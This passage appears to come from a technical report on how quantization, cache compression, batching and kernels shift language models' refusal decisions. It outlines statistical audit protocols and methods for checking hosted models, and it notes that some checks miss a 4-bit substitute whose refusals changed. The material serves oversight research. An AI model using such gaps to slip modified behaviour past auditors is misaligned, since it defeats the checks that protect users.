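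Flips in both directions are also common in tests of ability. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) showed that compressed models with nearly unchanged accuracy often gave different answers from the originals on 5% or more of the questions. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The typical share of answers that changed between right and wrong was about five times the typical change in accuracy. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of these they got different questions right.

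*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) reports a similar result for reward models, which score answers during RL. In a 4-bit version of Qwen3-8B, 1.21% of decisions flipped, while accuracy fell by only 0.20 points. The paper explicitly does not count these flips as damage. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) explains that flip rates are hard to compare across tests because they depend on how many decisions already had margins near zero.

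Net shift is the better measure of whether a build complies with harmful requests more or less often overall, and therefore of how many harmful answers a large population of users will receive if their requests resemble those in the test. Individual flips matter when some requests are much more dangerous than others. If a model stops refusing to explain how to make a nerve agent and starts refusing to write an insult, the net shift is zero but the risk has risen.

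The number of flips also shows how strongly a change disturbs borderline decisions, as long as there is a milder change to compare it with. Mistral-7B lost 9 refusals and gained 10 with an 8-bit cache, and lost 50 and gained 44 with a 4-bit cache. The 4-bit cache therefore flipped about five times as many decisions, even though neither cache changed the refusal rate by more than about a percentage point.

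Most of these flips would be hard to notice in a service that samples its answers. In Kaya's forced-start test with sampling, two 16-bit runs of Llama-3.2-3B disagreed on 18.9% of prompts, while a 16-bit run and a 4-bit run disagreed on 19.4%. For Qwen2.5-3B, the figures were 15.1% and 18.1%. Neither difference was large enough to distinguish from chance.

A net change in refusals can still hide damage if it combines harmful and harmless requests. With a 2-bit cache, Yi-1.5-9B complied with 55% of the unsafe prompts it had previously refused, while its refusals of safe prompts rose from 2% to 85%. Averaging refusals over both sets would make the model appear more cautious.

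## How should a safety audit control for numerical effects?

An auditor measuring how often a model refuses harmful requests can run the test on a fixed, deterministic set-up or on the developer's production servers. Other evaluators can reproduce results from the fixed set-up, but users may never encounter it. Tests on the production servers measure what users actually get, but the results can change from one run to the next.

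The right set-up depends on the purpose of the audit. To compare two versions of a model, or to trace a strange answer to its cause, an auditor should use a deterministic set-up, with one engine version, batch-invariant kernels, the same type and number of GPUs, and either greedy decoding or fixed seeds. Any difference between the versions then comes from the weights. To advise on a release, an auditor needs results from the production set-up, with its usual batches, caches, compressed formats and sampling temperature. The two set-ups usually differ because deterministic kernels are too slow for most production systems.

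The auditor can link the two set-ups by moving from one to the other in steps and running the same prompts at each step. Suppose a model complies with 5.0% of harmful requests on the deterministic set-up, 5.2% with standard kernels, 5.1% with production batches, 7.9% once the engine also compresses its cache, and 8.4% once it also samples its answers. The net shifts of +0.2, −0.1, +2.8 and +0.5 points add up to the whole difference of 3.4 points, most of which comes from compressing the cache. Counts of flipped labels don't add up like this, because a label can flip at one step and flip back at the next. The size of each shift depends on the order of the changes, so Wu and Xu also measured each change on its own.

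An auditor with little time should start with the changes that are likely to matter most. Kadadekar recommends testing quantization first, then the production batch size, and finally which requests share a batch.

### The protocol, step by step

1. Identify the exact weights that the service runs. The auditor should record the file's hash, a short code that changes if any bit of the file changes, and how the developer converted the file from the trained weights. The model's name is not enough, since BF16 and FP16 copies of the same master weights can behave very differently, as Gao and Gao found.

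2. Record the serving configuration. For models that evaluators run themselves, Pape and colleagues recommend reporting the engine and its version, the model file and its precision, the hardware, the decoding settings, the prompt format and any relevant optimizations. They also recommend publishing the software environment, for example as a container that others can run. A numerical audit should add the formats of the intermediate values and the key-value cache, the attention kernel, the batch sizes, and how the GPUs divide the work.

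3. Check that the settings took effect. Wu and Xu use a replay test, which reruns the same inputs in the same batches and allows the logits to differ by at most one millionth. In a batch test, the server's records should also show which requests really ran together, which they seldom did in Kadadekar's study of batch composition.

4. Give every configuration the same prompts, and compare the answers in pairs. The prompts should include plainly harmful requests, borderline ones, harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and ordinary questions that test ability. If labels on the ordinary questions flip as often as labels on the harmful requests, the change is disturbing the model's answers in general rather than its refusals in particular.

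5. Include a change that should not matter. Kaya used an 8-bit copy of each model, which flipped labels without a clear net shift. The auditor has to check that the baseline really is harmless. Kaya's 8-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B for llama.cpp complied 2.8 points less often than the 16-bit version, a difference that was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests.

6. Repeat each prompt several times if the service samples its answers.

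7. Check a sample of the judge's labels by hand, without knowing which configuration produced each answer.

8. Report the flips in each direction, the net shift and its uncertainty. Pape and colleagues also recommend publishing the score for every prompt, so that readers can make their own paired comparisons.

The number of repeats in step 6 depends on the temperature. Larsen compared the majority label of three answers from Llama 3.1 8B with the majority label of five. The two labels matched for 99.7% of requests under greedy decoding, 97.4% at a temperature of 0.3, and 94.8% at 1. Larsen therefore recommends one answer per prompt under greedy decoding, three at low temperatures, and more at higher ones.

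A majority label can hide a serious risk. If a model gives a harmful answer in 5% of attempts, its majority label will almost always be a refusal, but a user who asks 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. An auditor would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing one. It makes sense to run that many on a few very dangerous requests, and to report the share of harmful answers instead of the majority label. To estimate an overall refusal rate, adding new prompts is usually more informative than repeating old ones.

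### Errors by the judge

Automatic judges can produce far more apparent flips than rounding does. Larsen found that Claude 3.5 Haiku gave different labels to 3.61% of pairs of identical answers from Qwen2.5-7B. At that rate, a comparison of 1,900 prompts would produce about 69 false flips even if every answer stayed the same. Kadadekar's corrected flip rate for batching, 0.16%, would produce about three real ones. The judge sampled its labels at a temperature of one, so greedy decoding might have reduced these disagreements. A simple precaution is to judge each distinct text once and give every identical copy the same label.

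Other errors are systematic. In Kaya's test with a forced start, the judge labeled an estimated 21.1% of Qwen2.5-3B's answers harmful, while human labelers put the figure at 38.3%. The judge and the humans disagreed on 27.9% of the answers cut off by the length limit, but on only 12.9% of complete ones. Raising the limit would probably have reduced the error more than using a better judge.

The choice of answers to check by hand also matters. Kadadekar reviewed only cases whose automatic score had changed, which can expose false flips but not flips that the scorer missed. Kaya reviewed every pair of answers that the judge had labelled differently, plus 25 random pairs labelled harmful both times and 25 labelled harmless both times. The random pairs can reveal missed flips, but the estimate becomes imprecise when so few of them represent hundreds of unchecked pairs.

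### How many prompts are enough?

If a fraction p of labels flip, the chance of seeing no flip in n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the auditor needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For a flip rate of 0.16%, this gives about 1,900 prompts. For small rates, n is close to 3/p. By the same rule, if none of 400 labels flip, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, nearly five times Kadadekar's corrected figure.

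The precision of the net shift depends on how many labels flip in either direction. Let f be the share of labels that flip and d the net shift. A 90% interval for the shift is approximately

d ± 1.645 · √((f − d²)/n).

When d is small, the half-width is close to 1.645 · √(f/n).

| Labels that flip | 90% interval with 400 pairs | 90% interval with 2,000 pairs | Pairs needed for ±1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
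| 1% | ±0.8 points | ±0.4 points | about 270 |
| 5% | ±1.8 points | ±0.8 points | about 1,350 |
| 10% | ±2.6 points | ±1.2 points | about 2,700 |
| 20% | ±3.7 points | ±1.6 points | about 5,400 |

The top row is rough, because 400 pairs would contain only about four flips.

Pairing greatly reduces the number of prompts an auditor needs. Suppose a model complies with 45% of a set of jailbreak prompts in both configurations. If the auditor used 400 different prompts for each configuration, the 90% interval for the difference would be ±5.8 points. With the same 400 prompts in both and a flip rate of 10%, it would be ±2.6 points. Without pairing, the auditor would need about five times as many prompts per configuration to get the same precision.

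These calculations assume that the prompts are independent. Twenty rewordings of one request are not 20 independent tests, because whatever makes the model's answer borderline probably affects all of them. When a test set includes such rewordings, the auditor should calculate the uncertainty over the underlying requests, as Kaya did with SORRY-Bench.

### McNemar's test and equivalence margins

McNemar's test checks for a net shift using only the prompts whose labels changed. If the configurations have the same overall refusal rate, each flip is equally likely to go either way. Suppose 20 labels flip, 15 towards compliance and 5 towards refusal. Under that assumption, a split at least this uneven has a probability of 4.1%, so it would be significant at the usual 5% level. A split of 14 to 6 would not be significant, because the corresponding probability is 11.5%.

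The test cannot reach the 5% significance level with fewer than six flips, because even five flips would all go in the same direction 6.25% of the time by chance. At a flip rate of 0.16%, an auditor would need about 3,750 prompts to expect six flips. A null result on a few hundred prompts therefore provides almost no evidence about whether batching shifts refusals.

The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of tests. An auditor who compares 20 harmless configurations with a reference at the 5% level should expect about one significant result. Kaya used Holm's correction. For 20 tests, it requires the smallest p-value to be below 5%/20, the next smallest below 5%/19, and so on. Kaya also wrote down the main tests and the rules for interpreting them before seeing the data.

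To show that a change is harmless, an auditor needs an equivalence test. The auditor first sets a margin, which is the largest acceptable shift. Two configurations count as equivalent if the whole 90% interval for the shift lies within that margin. Kaya chose a margin of ±5 points. With a forced start, 4-bit rounding flipped 104 of Llama-3.2-3B's 562 labels (18.5%), but the flips cancelled exactly. The 90% interval ran from −3.0 to +3.0 points, so the two versions counted as equivalent. The shift in the human labels was +0.7 points, with an interval from −9.1 to +10.7. That shift isn't significant either, but the interval is too wide to establish equivalence.

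A margin of 5 points may be reasonable for a model that complies with 45% of jailbreak prompts. For a model that complies with 1% of direct requests, the same margin would allow a rise to nearly 6%. Stricter margins require more pairs. If 10% of pairs flip and the margin is ±1 point, 2,700 pairs are enough only if the measured shift is almost exactly zero. For an 80% chance of passing when the true shift is zero, the auditor needs about 8,600 pairs, compared with about 340 for a margin of ±5 points.

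### Kernel contracts

An audit covers a model in one configuration, but the developer may change the engine soon afterward. Wu and Xu propose a kernel contract, a written rule that limits how far a new configuration may drift from a reference and specifies what happens if the drift exceeds that limit. The rule applies to each class of prompt separately, because an average over all prompts can hide large changes in one class.

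A contract can limit differences in logits and probabilities, changes in the model's choices, and speed and memory use. Some limits are strict, while others allow a set share of prompts to exceed them. The contract also specifies what the system must record so engineers can trace a violation to its cause.

Wu and Xu tested seven configurations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct against an FP32 reference. They sorted their 500 questions into overlapping classes: the full set, 129 questions on high-stakes subjects such as health and law, 79 long questions, and 62 with a logit margin below 0.5.

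| What the contract limits | Limit | Prompts | Action if exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile of the largest logit difference | 0.50 | Every class | Use a safer route |
| Share of prompts with an average log importance ratio above 0.05 in size | 15% | Every class | Use a safer route |
| Mean KL divergence | 0.002 | Every class | Return to the reference |
| Share of greedy tokens that change | 2% | All 500 | Use a safer route |
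| 5th percentile of the overlap between the top five tokens | At least 80% | High-stakes | Return to the reference |
| 95th percentile of response time | 50 milliseconds | All 500 | Log it |
| Difference between two replays | 0.000001 | All 500 | Return to the reference |

Routing the affected class to an FP16 kernel might be safer, since vLLM in FP16 stayed within every limit in this test. The three ordinary BF16 configurations would have passed a check on the full set, where they exceeded the importance-ratio threshold on 9–11% of prompts, within the 15% allowance. But they exceeded it on 27–34% of the low-margin prompts. FP8 weights and BF16 textbook attention exceeded the KL limit, so the rule was to return to the reference.

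Wu and Xu recommend checking a new configuration in stages. Engineers first run a fixed set of prompts, then copy live requests to the new configuration without showing users its answers, and then let it answer a small share of real traffic. After full release, they keep comparing a sample of requests with the reference. Each comparison needs an extra forward pass, so checking every request would take a lot of compute.

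### Do limits on logits track harm?

One objection to such contracts is that a small change in logits may cause a harmful answer, while a large one may change nothing important. Kaya's results support both points. Half the usual 4-bit error barely affected how well Llama-3.2-3B predicted text, but it still shifted the model's compliance with jailbreaks. MXFP4 worsened Qwen2.5-3B's predictions more than any other working build in the main comparison, but it caused no significant shift in harmful answers when the start of the answer was forced.

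Wu and Xu recommend limiting total variation and KL divergence directly, because the largest logit difference greatly overstates the change in probabilities. The contract would then be a better measure of change, but it still wouldn't measure harm.

Total variation at a single token bounds how much the probability of a harmful choice can change there, but these bounds add up over a whole answer. Changing the batch size caused a total variation of about 0.011 at the first token. If later tokens were similar, the bound for a 100-token answer would exceed 100% and so could not rule out any change.

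Wu and Xu tested a contract with no limit on refusals, although their framework allows one. Their high-stakes prompts were ordinary questions on sensitive subjects, and they examined only the first token of each answer. A contract for a safety audit should therefore include a class of harmful requests, with an equivalence margin for the compliance rate. For the few most dangerous requests, it could treat any confirmed flip to compliance as a violation. The numerical limits would still be an easy way to detect changes in the software, and exceeding one would be a good reason to repeat the safety test.

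### Services whose configuration the auditor can't see

When a company hosts the model, an outsider usually can't see the weight format, batch size or hardware. For hosted models, Pape and colleagues recommend reporting the provider, the exact model identifier, the date, every setting sent with the request, and any version code the service returns. If the service is a router, which passes requests to other providers, the auditor should also record which provider answered each request and whether the router retried any. Hidden components may change at any time, so the auditor should repeat important tests and treat each result as valid for the date it was obtained.

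If the model's weights are public, the auditor can run a trusted copy and test whether the service's answers are consistent with the copy's. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) does this by ranking each answer from the service among answers from the local copy. If the service runs the same model, every rank is equally likely. Too many high or low ranks suggest a different model or a modified one.

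Honest providers also differ from one another, because they choose different temperatures, penalties and system prompts. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, tried to separate these choices from the secret use of a cheaper model for some requests. Their method gives every answer a score,

z = Σ (s_t − H_t) / √(Σ σ_t²),

where s_t is how surprising token t is to the trusted copy, measured as the negative logarithm of its probability. H_t is the average surprise that the copy would expect at that point, and σ_t² is its variance. The auditor finds the temperature at which the scores add up to about zero, which absorbs differences that affect all the answers. Answers that still score above 3 are suspicious. The auditor counts them and compares the total with a limit set from many legitimate configurations.

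With 200 requests, the method raised a false alarm in at most 6.9% of audits for each of 26 ordinary honest services. When a substitute model answered a tenth of the requests, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 tests. One audit cost less than 16 cents in service charges. In one test, though, the method almost never detected that the provider was using the previous release of the same model.

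This test is much less useful for detecting quantization. Mei and colleagues included 4-bit weights among the legitimate configurations, so the limit allows them by design. When a service ran a 4-bit model and the answers were short, the test flagged it in at most 1.3% of audits. A service can therefore pass the test while running a 4-bit copy of the stated model whose refusal behavior has changed.

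The verification method in *DiFR* is more sensitive because the provider and the auditor use the same random numbers. The auditor feeds a finished answer through the trusted copy in one pass and computes which token that copy would have chosen at each position. If the provider's token differs, its score is the gap between the two tokens' totals, including the random numbers. When the provider is honest, rounding differences mostly cause small gaps at near-ties. Over 98% of tokens usually match exactly, so the auditor averages the scores over many tokens.

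*DiFR* reports nearly perfect detection of 4-bit weights within 300 tokens, while detecting an 8-bit key-value cache typically took 1,000 to 5,000. Detection was harder when the honest configurations varied. For the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B, the standard score could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from the agreed 1.0 when the honest set included two types of GPU, though a few thousand tokens were enough on matching hardware. The Hugging Face version of that model also differed from the vLLM version about as much as a version with an 8-bit cache did. The auditor therefore has to decide which differences are acceptable before setting a detection threshold.

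At temperature zero there are no random numbers to share, so an auditor can apply this method to public models without the provider's help. A more sensitive version can detect 4-bit weights from only two tokens, but the provider has to send compressed copies of the model's internal values. From these values, an auditor can tell that the right model could have processed the text, but not that the model generated it.

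All of these methods need a trusted copy of the weights, so an outsider can't use them on models whose weights are secret. Evaluators inside the company might be able to. They could also send the same prompts to a reference copy and the production servers, if they have access to both.

### What official guidance asks for

METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, drew on the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to outline a safety framework for developers. The framework requires evaluations to meet scientific standards for internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the test supports its conclusion about the system tested, and external validity means that the conclusion also holds outside the test. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects practices that may promote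 the same three standards, from test design to documentation.

According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, the Code also requires developers who sign it to have qualified outside evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. Developers are exempt if a model is already proven to be comparably safe, or if they can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The evaluators' access may include logits and internal activations. With logits, an evaluator could find the requests on which refusal and compliance are nearly tied and test those across configurations.

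The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments until March 2026 on a draft guide to benchmark tests of language models. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations as only beginning to emerge. The draft's practices are voluntary, as Princeton University researchers note in their comments. A separate NIST report recommends statistical models that split the variation in benchmark scores into its sources. An auditor could include the serving configuration as one of those sources.

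NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes refusal tests and other tests of safeguards from its best-practice document on evaluations.

An evaluator needs a repeatable reference test for reproducibility and a paired comparison with the production system for external validity, and the report has to state the numeric formats of each. A general requirement of reproducibility doesn't specify which numeric format to use or record. A developer could meet it with a deterministic test that gives the same answers on every run but lacks external validity because the production servers use a compressed cache that changes the refusal rate.
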